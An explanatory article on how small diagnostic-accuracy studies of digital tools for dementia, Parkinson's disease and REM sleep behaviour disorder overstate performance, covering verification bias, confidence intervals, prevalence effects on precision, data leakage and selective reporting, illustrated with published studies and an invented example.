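At its lower threshold, the tool in the invented study flags 18 of the 20 patients and 4 of the 20 controls. Suppose that nobody knew the diagnoses beforehand, and that specialists examine all 22 flagged people but only half of the 18 unflagged ones, finding one patient and eight healthy people among those nine. Among the people examined, sensitivity is 18 out of 19, or 95%, instead of 90%, and specificity is 8 out of 12, or 67%, instead of 80%. Precision stays at 82%. Statisticians call this verification bias, and *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* also reports that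 it raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. If specialists examine none of the unflagged people, they find no missed cases, and the calculated sensitivity of any tool is 100%.

Researchers can correct this by choosing the unflagged people at random and weighting the results. Here each of the nine counts as two people, which restores the totals of two missed cases and 16 unflagged controls. The FDA guidance allows such designs if the researchers adjust their estimates.

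A different problem arises when unflagged people get a weaker check. Suppose specialists examined all 125 people the ordinary tool flagged in the group of 1,000, and researchers looked up the rest in the records. The researchers would find only 6 of the 20 missed cases and report a sensitivity of 93% instead of 80%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive X-ray test. The researchers relied on follow-up for the other 74.

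### When the tool and the doctors share their evidence

If doctors diagnose impairment partly from a word-recall test, a program that receives the same scores will agree with them partly because both used the same information, a problem called incorporation bias. *The REFER (REFer for EchocaRdiogram) protocol* describes a sensible precaution in a planned heart failure study. An expert panel first decides on each patient without the facts used in the new rule, and only then sees them.

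The precaution is harder to copy for dementia, because a diagnosis rests largely on what relatives say and on tests of memory and language, which many tools also measure. *Agentic Cognitive Profiling* (2026) describes a program that takes spoken answers to a word-list test and to items from the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a standard short test. Its results would mean much less if the clinic had used the same tests to diagnose its patients.

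Aaronson, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Self- and Informant-Report Cognitive Decline Discordance and Mild Cognitive Impairment Diagnosis*, built a model based on how much a person and a "study partner", usually a spouse, disagree about the person's decline. In 279 new pairs, it detected MCI with 50% sensitivity and 97% specificity. In the group used to build the model, the diagnostic criteria included the Clinical Dementia Rating, a scale that relies on interviews with the patient and someone close to them, who was probably often the study partner. The researchers removed a memory question from their depression scale because it overlapped with the reports of decline, but those reports still overlap with the diagnosis.

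### Five agents reading clinical notes

Tian, Fard and colleagues published a study of Mass General Brigham's note-reading system in *npj Digital Medicine* in January 2026. According to Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?*, the study scored the system against the judgments of clinicians who had reviewed patients' charts and marked whether each contained a cognitive concern. The study therefore tests whether the system agrees with people who read the same records, and the system cannot find a patient whose doctors never wrote anything down.

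CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), a page by the developers' research group, describes the five programs, or agents. One reads the notes and answers yes or no. Two review its errors, one covering missed cases and the other false alarms, and the last two use those reviews to improve the first program's written instructions. The cycle repeats until the results reach a target. On the more realistic set of notes, specificity was 98%, but sensitivity was 62%, down from 91% on the balanced development notes, even though both sets came from the same registry.

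CLAI attributes the fall in sensitivity to a "prevalence shift", but prevalence alone cannot change sensitivity, which is calculated only from people with the condition. Adding 380 healthy controls to the invented study would cut prevalence from 50% to 5%, and the tool would still flag 15 of the 20 patients. The agent that answers yes or no also classifies each patient's notes without information about how many other patients are well, so something else must have differed between the two sets.

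Chance alone is not enough to explain the fall in sensitivity from 91% to 62%. The system had 16 apparent missed cases, which at 62% sensitivity implies about 42 patients with a concern. The 95% confidence interval for 26 correct out of 42 is roughly 47% to 75%, well below 91%. TechTarget's *How a multi-agent AI system can help identify cognitive decline* reports that the developers expected lower sensitivity from a conservative design, but that does not explain the fall either, because the same design had produced the 91%.

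The mix of cases may have changed. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that sensitivity often falls when a test moves to a group with lower prevalence because such groups tend to contain more borderline patients, and tests make most of their errors near the borderline. In their simulations with 20% prevalence, a test had 85% sensitivity when people were spread continuously from healthy to ill, and 98% when the ill and the healthy formed two separate clusters. This would explain the Mass General Brigham result only if the positive patients in the second set were harder to recognise. If the developers had drawn more positive patients at random for the first set, the mix of cases would be the same in both.

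Over-tuning has better support. The 91% comes from the notes that the agents had used to revise their instructions. The developers also tested a version whose instructions human experts had refined, and HealthDay gives F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and precision, for both. The agents' version scored 0.93 on the development notes and 0.74 on the new notes, while the experts' version scored 0.87 and 0.81. F1 depends on prevalence, but both versions were tested on the same patients, and the agents' score fell about three times as much.

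Wrong labels also account for part of the fall in sensitivity. Experts re-read the disputed records without knowing which verdict came from the system, and agreed with the system in 7 of its 16 apparent missed cases. If those seven patients had no cognitive concern, sensitivity was 26 out of 35, or 74%, still well below 91%.

Even that correction is too generous, because the experts re-reviewed only the tool's apparent errors. Each changed label turns an error into a success, while patients whom the clinicians and the tool both wrongly cleared are not re-reviewed. Both answered "no" for more than 80 patients. If the experts had found a concern in five of them, sensitivity would be 26 out of 40, or 65%. The FDA guidance recommends re-testing a random sample of the agreements along with the disagreements. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory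 Panel* (2026) reports a study of infection tests in which a third test supported the new product in 55 of 86 disagreements. The researchers still changed none of their results, because re-testing only the disagreements could not show which test had been right.

The seven reversals also reflect what was in the notes more than whether the patients were impaired. Hossein Estiri, who co-wrote the study, told Live Science that the system often did not flag a patient when the notes described no memory problem or confusion, even if the record listed a diagnosis elsewhere. The original reviewers had the complete records, according to the trade outlet Fierce Healthcare. A patient with a listed diagnosis may well be impaired even if the notes describe no symptoms, and someone using the system for screening would want to count that patient as a missed case.

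### Functional decline defined by codes

A movement tool can be scored against a measurement such as walking speed over a few metres, but large databases seldom contain one. In *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories*, Kudamala, Kuruvikkattil and colleagues (2026) used All of Us, a US research programme that collects health records. They counted anyone with a code for difficulty in walking, unsteadiness, reduced mobility, muscle weakness or an unspecified fall as a case of decline. Of 297,861 people, 11.1% had at least one of these codes. The model predicted decline from age, gender and up to three years of 12 routine measurements, such as haemoglobin and blood pressure, including how each had changed.

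The AUC was 0.797, compared with 0.680 for age and gender alone. It was 0.727 after the researchers paired each case with a control of the same gender and nearly the same age, so the measurements add information beyond age and gender. Part of that information, however, reflects medical care. The strongest single predictor was the number of sodium tests a person had had, ahead of any test result. People who frequently see doctors have more tests and more chances to receive a code for unsteadiness, while someone who walks just as badly but stays away from doctors counts as a healthy control.

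When Kudamala and colleagues removed the counts of tests, the AUC fell only to 0.789. They conclude that the model relies mainly on physiology, which is plausible but not certain. Albumin, a blood protein, was missing for 32% of the cases and 51% of the controls. They filled such gaps with the median, and a model can learn to recognise that repeated value as a sign of missing data.

The codes also make it unclear how early the model detects decline. With the last 12 months of measurements left out, the AUC was still 0.740, which the researchers describe as a warning up to a year ahead. But that year is counted back from the first code, and some of these people may already have been walking badly for more than a year by then. Kudamala and colleagues acknowledge that the codes capture "documented recognition rather than objective functional performance", and propose checking the model against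 measured walking speed or a short battery of physical tests.

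## What high precision in a small cohort can and cannot show

Suppose that every reference diagnosis in the invented study is correct. The tool flagged 15 people, all of them patients, so its precision was 100%. A clinic could not expect the same result, for two reasons. First, the study had only 40 participants, so it may by chance have missed errors that a larger study would find. Second, half the participants were patients, whereas most people in the general population are well, which gives the tool far more opportunities for a false alarm. A larger study with the same mix of people would fix only the first problem.

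### How much chance can hide

The exact 95% confidence interval for 15 correct flags out of 15 runs from 78% to 100%. The lower end is the point at which such a clean result becomes a rarity. If the tool's true precision were 78.2%, 15 flags in a row would all be correct only 2.5% of the time, because 0.782 to the power of 15 is 0.025. With a lower true precision it would happen less often still. The same method, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, gives these intervals for the invented study:

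| | Higher threshold | 95% interval | Lower threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 15 of 20 (75%) | 51–91% | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68–99% |
| Specificity | 20 of 20 (100%) | 83–100% | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56–94% |
| Precision | 15 of 15 (100%) | 78–100% | 18 of 22 (82%) | 60–95% |

The intervals for precision apply only to groups in which half the people are patients.

An ordinary tool can produce a perfect result when it is tested on only 20 controls. A tool that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people has a 36% chance of flagging none of the 20 (0.95 to the power of 20), and one that wrongly flags 10% still has a 12% chance. If 20 research groups each tested a tool with the 10% rate on 20 controls, two or three would probably report 100% specificity, and their papers would get the most attention.

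By the rule of three, a tool that raises no false alarms among n healthy people could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3/n. If the true rate is r, the chance of no false alarms among n people is (1 − r) to the power of n. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = −3.0. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. This upper limit is about 15% with 20 controls, 3% with 100 and 0.3% with 1,000.

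The rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The intervals in the table allow 2.5% on each side, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n, so the table gives a lowest plausible specificity of 83% and the rule gives 85%. The rule also becomes too pessimistic for very small groups. With five controls, it gives an upper limit of 60% for the false alarm rate, while the exact one-sided limit is 45%.

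About half of the 43 studies collected in *Digital biomarkers derived from wearable and portable devices in prodromal Parkinson’s disease* had fewer than 50 controls. Even if a tool raised no false alarms among 50 controls, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, by the rule of three.

### Specificity measured on five people

The number of controls used to calculate a figure can be much smaller than the number in the study. WATCH-PD was a one-year study of smartwatch and smartphone tests in people with early Parkinson's disease. *Wearable Sensor-Based Assessments for Remotely Screening Early-Stage Parkinson’s Disease* (Johnson, Kantartjis and colleagues, 2024) used its data on 82 patients and 50 controls of similar age from 17 centres. Participants did tasks such as tapping on a screen, walking, holding out their arms and sustaining an "ahh" sound, and software turned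 the recordings into 3,621 features. The classifier had 92.3% accuracy, 90% sensitivity and 100% specificity.

The reported figures, including the 100%, are medians of 100 tests. For each test, the researchers set aside a new random 10% of the participants, trained the classifier on the rest, and tested it on the people they had set aside. An accuracy of 92.3% is 12 out of 13, and the lower quartile, 84.6%, is 11 out of 13, so each test group had 13 people. With the study's mix of patients and controls, about five of them would be healthy, so the 100% does not come from a single test of all 50 controls.

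A median specificity of 100% therefore means that at least half of these tiny groups contained no false alarm. A classifier that wrongly flags 13% of healthy people would produce no false alarms in about half of all groups of five, since 0.87 to the power of five is 0.50. The lower quartile of specificity was 80%, or four controls out of five, so at least a quarter of the groups did contain a false alarm. Together, the two figures fit a true specificity of roughly 87% to 94%. The estimate is rough because the number of controls must have varied between splits.

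Repeating the split 100 times reuses the same 50 controls and adds no new people. Even if the classifier had never wrongly flagged any of them, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate would be about 6%, by the rule of three.

Johnson and colleagues also tested their method on mPower, an iPhone study whose participants reported their own diagnoses. Using only the features available in both studies, they found a median specificity of 75% in WATCH-PD, with the middle half of the test groups ranging from 62.5% to 90.6%. A model trained and tested on mPower's 448 patients and 1,155 controls had 94.6% specificity and 67.5% sensitivity, and the middle half of its specificity figures ranged only from 92.5% to 96.0%. The mPower recordings came from a phone alone and the diagnoses were less reliable, but the larger group gave a much steadier estimate of specificity.

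Johnson and colleagues ask for a larger independent study with more varied patients, and say that anyone the tool flags would need a clinical examination. They also compare its 92% accuracy with the 58% to 85% that earlier research found for doctors' diagnoses. That comparison is weak because the classifier was trained on and scored against diagnoses made by movement specialists, so this accuracy figure cannot show that the tool is better than they are. Also, 62% of the participants were patients, so labelling everyone ill would have been 62% accurate.

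### Why precision depends on who is tested

Take a tool with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and give it to 2,000 people. If half of them are ill, it flags 950 of the 1,000 ill people and 50 of the 1,000 healthy ones, and its precision is 95%. If one in 20 is ill, it flags 95 of the 100 ill people and 95 of the 1,900 healthy ones, and its precision is 50%. If one in 100 is ill, it flags 19 ill people and 99 healthy ones, and its precision is 16%. The tool makes errors at the same rate in all three groups. In general,

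precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

The first product is the share of the whole group that the tool flags correctly, and the second is the share it flags wrongly.

The calculation is shorter in odds, the number of ill people for each healthy one. A flag multiplies the odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, here 95% / 5% = 19. The odds rise from 1:1 to 19:1 in a group where half the people are ill, and from 1:19 to 1:1 in a group where one in 20 is ill.

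A program that flagged people at random would have a precision equal to the proportion of those tested who had the disease, so any precision figure should be reported with that baseline. *Actigraphy Meets AI* (Lopes, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.2% precision for a program that uses wrist movements to distinguish Parkinson's patients from controls. The study had 87 patients and 47 controls, so random flagging would have given 65%. The program detected 70 of the 87 patients and wrongly flagged two of the 47 controls. At those rates, its precision would be 16% among people of whom one in 100 had the disease.

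Even that figure is uncertain. All the controls had restless legs syndrome, an urge to move the legs that is usually worst in the evening, and healthy people might trigger fewer false alarms. On the other hand, the exact confidence interval for 45 correct results out of 47 extends down to 85%, and a specificity that low would reduce the 16% to about 5%. The abstract gives the specificity as 92.9%, while the results section gives 95.7%. The abstract probably repeats the figure from the study's second task by mistake, since that task had a comparison group of 42 and 39 out of 42 is 92.9%, whereas no whole number out of 47 gives that percentage.

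REM sleep behaviour disorder is harder to screen for than Parkinson's because its isolated form is rare. Lopes and colleagues put its prevalence at about 1% of people over 60. The review *From mechanisms to future therapy* gives sensitivities of 79% to 95% and specificities of 92% to 96% for three earlier studies of wrist sensors, one of which was in people who already had Parkinson's. At 1% prevalence, the highest sensitivity and specificity together would give a precision of 19%, and the lowest would give 9%.

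If specificity is exactly 100%, the second product in the formula is zero and precision is 100% at any prevalence. But a small study that finds no false alarms can only show that specificity is somewhere between its lower limit and 100%, and at low prevalence precision varies widely across that range. Suppose a clinic gives the tool from the invented study, at its higher threshold, to 2,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. With 75% sensitivity, it flags 75 of them. The study of 40 people is compatible with a specificity of 100%, 99% or 83.2%, which is the lower limit. At 100%, the tool flags no healthy people, and precision is 100%. At 99%, it flags 19 healthy people, and precision is 80%. At 83.2%, it flags 320 healthy people, and precision is 19%.

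### A wrist sensor and a questionnaire

Brink-Kjaer and colleagues have tried to solve the prevalence problem by requiring two tests to agree, first at one sleep centre and then across four cohorts. The earlier study, *Ambulatory detection of isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* (Brink-Kjaer, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), compared 41 patients with 42 controls, of whom 21 were sleep clinic patients without the disorder and 21 were community volunteers. Participants wore a wrist sensor at home for at least seven nights and answered nine questions about moving in their sleep, loss of smell, constipation and dizziness on standing. One program scored the movements, another scored the answers, and the combined test was positive only if both flagged the person.

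| | Patients flagged (of 41) | Controls flagged (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist sensor | 39 | 3 |
| Questionnaire | 37 | 3 |
| Both | 36 | 0 |

The two programs wrongly flagged different controls, so the combined test had 100% specificity and precision, and it missed only a few more patients. Each program wrongly flagged 3 of the 42 controls (7%), so if their errors were unrelated, both would wrongly flag the same healthy person about 0.5% of the time, or once in roughly 200 people. A study with 42 controls would usually include no such case. But at 1% prevalence, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would reduce precision to about 63%.

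Assuming that the movement test and the questionnaire make unrelated errors is also optimistic. Someone who thrashes about because of sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing during sleep) may both move like a patient and report the movements on the questionnaire. The paper lists sleep apnoea and other sleep disorders among the conditions that resemble this one.

The published confidence interval is too narrow. It runs from 95.7% to 100% for both specificity and precision, which is the exact interval for 83 correct results out of 83, the total number of participants. But specificity should be calculated from only the 42 controls, which gives a lower limit of 91.6%, and precision from only the 36 people flagged, which gives 90.3%. The journal version, *Ambulatory Detection of Isolated Rapid-Eye-Movement Sleep Behavior Disorder Combining Actigraphy and Questionnaire*, has 42 patients and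 prints the same interval. At 1% prevalence, a specificity of 95.7% would give a precision of 17%, while 91.6% would give about 10%. Both versions nevertheless report potential for large-scale screening of the general population.

*Physiological Signatures Derived from Wrist Accelerometry* (Brink-Kjaer, Abildgaard and colleagues, 2026) is newer and much larger, with 95 patients, 271 controls and 5,804 nights of recordings from four cohorts. Its program measures movement and also estimates sleep stages and variations in heartbeat and breathing from the wrist signal. The researchers trained it on three cohorts, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until every cohort had been the test group. The AUC was 0.955, compared with 0.843 for a version that used movement alone. They attribute the gain to the program's ability to distinguish REM sleep from other sleep, which makes sense for a disorder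 that occurs only in REM sleep. Adding a questionnaire gave 72% sensitivity and no false positives.

If all 271 controls had both tests, the highest plausible false-alarm rate is 3/271, or about 1.1%, by the rule of three. Among 10,000 people over 60, about 100 would have the disorder, and the test would find 72 of them. It could also flag up to 110 of the 9,900 others, for a precision of 40%. The stricter two-sided limit, 1.35%, gives 35%. The result is also consistent with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would give a precision of 88%. So 271 controls without a false alarm cannot show whether most of the people the test flags would have the disorder. To rule out a precision below 50% at this sensitivity and prevalence, the researchers would need more than 400 controls without a false alarm.

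The abstract does not give the number of controls who answered the questionnaire. A related study by Massimi and colleagues, which shares several authors with this one, had 297 controls, but only 158 of them had wrist recordings, according to the table in *Digital biomarkers derived from wearable and portable devices in prodromal Parkinson’s disease*. If the new preprint's combined result also came from 158 controls, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 1.9%, and precision at 1% prevalence could be as low as 28%.

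The next table gives the lowest plausible precision of two tools at different prevalences. The first column of results uses the invented tool with its specificity at the exact lower limit of 83.2%. The second uses the 2026 combination with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, which assumes that all 271 controls had both tests.

| Prevalence | Invented tool, 20 controls | Sensor and questionnaire, 271 controls |
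|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 98% |
| 20% | 53% | 94% |
| 5% | 19% | 77% |
| 2% | 8% | 57% |
| 1% | 4% | 40% |

A sleep clinic might be near the 20% row, because its patients come with sleep complaints. For such a clinic, the evidence for the combined test is already good, at least on false alarms. The uncertainty is about the last two rows, which apply to older people in general. The calculation also assumes that those people would trigger false alarms at the same rate as the study's controls.

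### What a small study is good for

Small studies are still useful because even a cohort of 40 can show that a tool does not work. If the hypothetical tool had found only 5 of the 20 patients, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 9% to 49%, and the researchers could drop it without recruiting anyone else.

Small studies can also answer practical questions that do not require a precise estimate of specificity. The 2022 study enrolled 108 people and analysed 83. Eight of the 25 exclusions were for an uncertain diagnosis. The rest were for practical reasons: seven people did not follow the instructions, four had defective or wrongly configured sensors, four withdrew, and two never received their study pack. The study also showed how long people need to wear the sensor. Scoring single nights gave 88.5% sensitivity and 86.2% specificity, and using all nights raised these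 to 95.1% and 92.9%, with little improvement after 7 to 10 nights. In WATCH-PD, participants completed 79% of the tests at clinic visits and 70% of those at home. A model trained on the clinic visits could also classify people from their home tests. The test groups were as small as before, so this is weak evidence about accuracy, but the completion rates are useful to anyone planning a larger trial.

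Another sound use, and the one the 2026 preprint proposes, is recruiting large numbers of people with REM sleep behaviour disorder for trials of drugs that might protect the brain. Each volunteer would still need a night in a sleep laboratory to confirm the diagnosis. In the group of 10,000 people, between 72 and 182 would go to the laboratory after a positive combined test, and 72 of them would have the disorder. That is at most about two and a half nights for each confirmed volunteer, compared with about 100 without the test. A precision of 40% would therefore work very well for recruitment, because the laboratory would identify the false alarms before anyone took a drug.

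The same 40% would be harder to defend if a health service offered the test to everyone over 60. Lopes and colleagues cite evidence that about 6.3% of people with the isolated disorder develop Parkinson's disease or a related condition each year. At the limit, 110 healthy people in every 10,000 would be told that they might have the disorder, and would have to wait for a laboratory bed to find out that they don't.

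## How testing methods inflate the scores of small studies

Chance can push a small study's score up or down, but some common testing methods push it only up, even when researchers use them in good faith. A group may use the same people to choose a tool's features and to test it, put recordings of one person in both the training and the test data, or try many models and report only the best. Journals may then favour the studies with the highest scores. These effects matter most when a study has few people and many measurements of each, as is usual for tools that detect decline.

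### How a model fits noise

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data that don't hold for other people. Suppose the researchers in the invented study compute 500 speech features for each of their 40 participants, and none of the features is related to the disease. The averages of the 20 patients and the 20 controls will still differ a little on every feature by chance. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.32.

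With 500 features, about 25 will show a gap that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The ten largest gaps will average about 0.84 standard deviations. If the researchers add those ten features into one score, reversing the sign where patients happen to score lower, the gaps add up to 8.4. Because the features are independent, the standard deviation of the score grows only with the square root of ten, to 3.2. The two groups are therefore 2.7 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them classifies about 91% of the 40 people correctly. On new people, the same score would be right half the time.

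Without any feature selection, a flexible model can separate two groups in a small study even if the labels are meaningless. A weighted sum of 39 features has 39 weights and a threshold to adjust, which is enough to separate any 20 of 40 people from the other 20.

*Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* (Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues, 2021) describes "blind spots", combinations of features that nobody in the study has. If each feature is either high or low, two features have four possible combinations and ten have 1,024. A study of 40 people can cover at most 40 of them. Two models can therefore give the same results for all 40 people but different results for almost everyone else, and researchers cannot tell from the study's data which model is right.

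### Choosing features on the test data

Cross-validation should expose a model that has fitted noise, because it tests each person with a version trained on others. It fails to do so if the researchers first use all 40 people's data to pick the ten features. The chosen features then reflect chance patterns in the test groups as well as the training groups, so accuracy stays near 90%.

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, measured this inflation on random numbers, where an unbiased test should give 50% accuracy. They generated 50 meaningless features for groups of 20 to 1,000 simulated people, reduced the features to about ten, and compared five testing procedures, each with both a flexible classifier and a simple one.

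| What the researchers chose using everyone, test people included | Accuracy on random numbers |
|---|---|
| Features and model settings, followed by ordinary cross-validation | Well above 50% in small groups, and still above it at 1,000 people |
| Features only | Above 50% at every group size |
| Model settings only | Above 50% at about half the group sizes with the flexible classifier, and at only one with the simple classifier |
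| Nothing (nested cross-validation) | About 50% at every group size |
| Nothing (a separate test group) | About 50% at every group size |

Choosing features on everyone's data inflated scores more than tuning settings on it, though Vabalas and colleagues note that their models relied heavily on feature selection and that others might not. They also tested data with a real but modest signal, in which ten of the 50 features differed between the groups by half a standard deviation. A perfect model could classify only about 79% of such people correctly. The accuracy measured with sound procedures rose to about 77% as samples approached 700 people. Ordinary cross-validation after choosing features on everyone's data often gave 100% in samples smaller than 60.

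The effect is as large in real data. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, used blood samples from 40 people with Parkinson's disease and 19 without, each with 22,277 measurements of gene activity. Selecting the measurements that best separated patients from controls gave an AUC of 0.998 when they did it before splitting the data, and 0.711 when they did it inside each training group. Selecting the measurements that varied most from person to person, without looking at the diagnoses, caused no inflation. The inflation comes from using the test people's diagnoses, so a paper that mentions selecting features in advance should state whether the researchers used the diagnoses to do it.

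Nested cross-validation fixes this problem. In the invented study, the researchers would divide the 40 people into ten groups of four and set one group aside. They would use only the other 36 people to choose the features, tune the settings with a second cross-validation, and train the model. They would then score the model on the four people set aside, discard it, and start over with the next group. The ten models may use different features, so the result describes the performance of the model-building procedure rather than of a finished tool.

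In *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014) credit the statistician Stone with separating the choice of a model from its assessment in 1974, and say that many researchers overlooked this distinction. They found that the result of a single run of nested cross-validation can depend a good deal on how the data are split into groups, so they repeat it 50 times and report the lowest, highest and average results.

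### An EEG study before and after nesting

In *Classification of sporadic Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease*, Takeoka, Yada and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish 10 healthy older adults, 23 people with Alzheimer's disease and 6 with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a rare and fatal dementia. They used one minute of each person's electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. They computed 1,030 features per person, then searched up to 16,480 possible sets of features. The best set, of 12 features, classified 38 of the 39 people (97%) correctly, but they had also used data from the people it was tested on to select it.

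With nested testing, accuracy fell to 85%, or 33 of 39 people. Labelling everyone as having Alzheimer's would have been 59% accurate. Most of the additional errors were healthy people wrongly classed as having the disease.

| | Best of the original search | Nested testing |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy older adults | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

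The model labelled four of the ten healthy people as having Alzheimer's. If one person in 20 had the disease and the rest were healthy, a tool with these error rates would have a precision of about 11%. With only ten healthy people, the confidence interval around the false alarm rate is wide, but false alarms are the worrying kind of error for screening.

Even the 85% is probably too high. Takeoka and colleagues used the algorithms that had performed best in the original search on all 39 people, ran the nested test with every number of features from 1 to 1,030, and reported the best result. They shuffled the diagnoses 10,000 times and never matched the original score, but that check seems to have kept the 12 chosen features fixed, so it would not reveal whether choosing them had inflated the score. They also tried the 12-feature model on two Creutzfeldt-Jakob patients from another source,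 and it misclassified both. Two patients are too few to show much, and the recording settings differed, but the researchers themselves call the model's external validity insufficient.

### One person in both training and test data

Sensors and microphones produce many samples per person, which makes a small study look large. In *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity*, Rahman (2026) studied groups of the same size as those in the invented study: 20 people with early signs of Parkinson's disease, mostly REM sleep behaviour disorder, and 20 healthy controls. Each had a functional MRI scan, which tracks brain activity over time, and Rahman cut the scans into several thousand two-dimensional images.

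In one study, every model scored about 99% or more when images were divided at random, so that images of the same brain appeared in both the training and test sets. When all of a person's images were kept in one set, accuracy was between 58% and 67%. The near-perfect scores came from very different models, large and small, which is a sign that the random split had made the task too easy.

When segments of one person's recording are in both the training and test data, a model can score well by recognising the person. Each participant has one diagnosis, so matching a test segment to someone in the training data is enough to get the diagnosis right. Ugail, Wirt and Howard tested this in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (2026), using EEG recordings from 63 people with and without depression. A model they trained only to recognise individuals recovered the diagnoses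 perfectly. A model trained on the diagnoses had an AUC of 0.9996 when two-second segments were divided at random, and 0.939 when each person's segments were all in either the training or the test data. The recordings may well contain a real signal of depression, but the AUC of 0.9996 is not evidence of it, because recognising people could produce the same score.

*Pilot Study Employing a Machine Learning Approach as a Potential Method* (Rashidi, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied the voices of eight people with Parkinson's disease and eight healthy controls. The participants recorded themselves holding an "ah" sound about twice a month for six months. The researchers cut the resulting 189 recordings into 777 segments of 2.5 seconds. They split the recordings five times, each time putting 70% in the training data and 30% in the test data. The best model had 95% accuracy and an AUC of 0.99.

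Rashidi and colleagues divided the recordings between training and test sets before cutting them into segments, so no recording had segments in both. But each person had about 12 recordings, so practically everyone in the test set was also in the training set. One of the two best models, k-nearest neighbours, labels a segment by a vote among the nine most similar training segments, which would often come from the same person. This method had performed worst in the group's earlier analysis of 81 other people, each recorded in a single session. They credit the improvement to their new way of selecting features, but a simpler explanation is that the model recognised voices from its training data.

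The classifier could also have separated the groups by differences other than the disease. The patients, but not the controls, made their first recordings in a hospital sound booth with a studio microphone. The patients were also about 15 years older on average, and age and sex alone gave an AUC of 0.844. The researchers call their results preliminary and ask for validation split by participant, but in their discussion they present the number of recordings as an advantage over a study of 115 patients and 108 controls. The sample size for estimating how the tool would do on a new person is 16. Even if a test split by participant had classified all 16 people correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 79% to 100%.

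The size of the inflation varies. Datta and Miranda Soberanis re-analysed a much-used collection of 195 voice recordings from 32 people. The AUC was 0.892 when recordings were divided at random between training and testing, and 0.780 when each person's recordings were kept together, though the two tests also differed in some smaller details. In a second collection, with 5,875 recordings from 42 people with Parkinson's disease, the task was to predict symptom severity. The model explained about 10% of the variation in severity when the data were divided by recording, but did slightly worse than giving everyone the average score when they were divided by person. A more flexible model did not recover the loss in either collection.

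The remedy is to split the data by person, so that all of one participant's recordings are in either the training set or the test set. With few participants, researchers can test on one person at a time and train on all the others. *Region-Specific Information-Theoretic Feature Representation of Wearable Plantar Insole Signals* makes the same case for walking data, in which one person often contributes several walks at different speeds. The rule also applies to the inner folds of nested cross-validation. If one person's recordings are spread across those folds, researchers will tune the model to recognise individuals, and the outer test will then give a poor result even though the idea may have been reasonable.

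### Reporting the best of many attempts

A study that never puts the same person in both the training and test data can still inflate its score by testing many models and reporting the best one. Suppose the invented study holds out eight people for testing. A model that guesses, with a 50% chance of being right about each person, will get at least seven of them right 3.5% of the time. If the researchers test 20 such models whose guesses are independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one gets seven or more right. They could then report an accuracy of at least 87.5% for a model that only guesses.

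Small test groups give very unstable scores. Berisha and colleagues (2021) cite an analysis of brain scans in depression that tried 48 model configurations on randomly drawn groups. Accuracy ranged from 35% to 95% with 20 people in the test group and from 51% to 79% with 100. Rahman tested on four people at a time, and his best model averaged in the mid-60s over repeated draws but reached 81% on the most favourable one. In the body of the paper he calls 81% an optimistic upper bound, but the abstract includes it in a range of "more realistic" estimates, 60–81%.

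*Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2025) cites theoretical work in which this error grows with √(t/n), where t is the number of times researchers use a test set and n is the number of people in it. Using the test set four times as often doubles the possible inflation, and offsetting that increase takes four times as many people.

The standard protection against inflated scores is a locked test set. The researchers set some people aside before any analysis and use the others to fix the features, the settings and the threshold. They then score the locked group once. If they change the model because of the result, that group has become training data and they need a new one. A locked test set works poorly in a study of 40 people, because a locked group of eight gives an almost useless estimate. Nested cross-validation is better at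 that size, provided the researchers also choose between models inside the inner loop.

Neither method prevents the bias that comes from many studies reusing the same data. Many speech researchers work on the same few public collections of recordings. If a group picks its features because earlier papers found them useful in those recordings, it has indirectly used the test participants' diagnoses, even if it never opened the test file. Avoiding this requires testing on new participants.

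### Why accuracy falls as studies grow

Readers can rarely tell how many models a group tried, but signs of the practice appear when many studies are compared. In *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022) reviewed 77 studies that used speech to separate people with dementia or other cognitive impairment from healthy controls. They found that reported accuracy fell as sample size grew, although more training data should make a model better, or at least no worse. Across the 59 classifiers with usable figures, accuracy fell by 0.04 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the sample size. If that is the natural logarithm, their equation gives about 87% for an Alzheimer's study of 40 people and 78% for one of 400. For other kinds of cognitive impairment, accuracy was nine percentage points lower at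 any given sample size.

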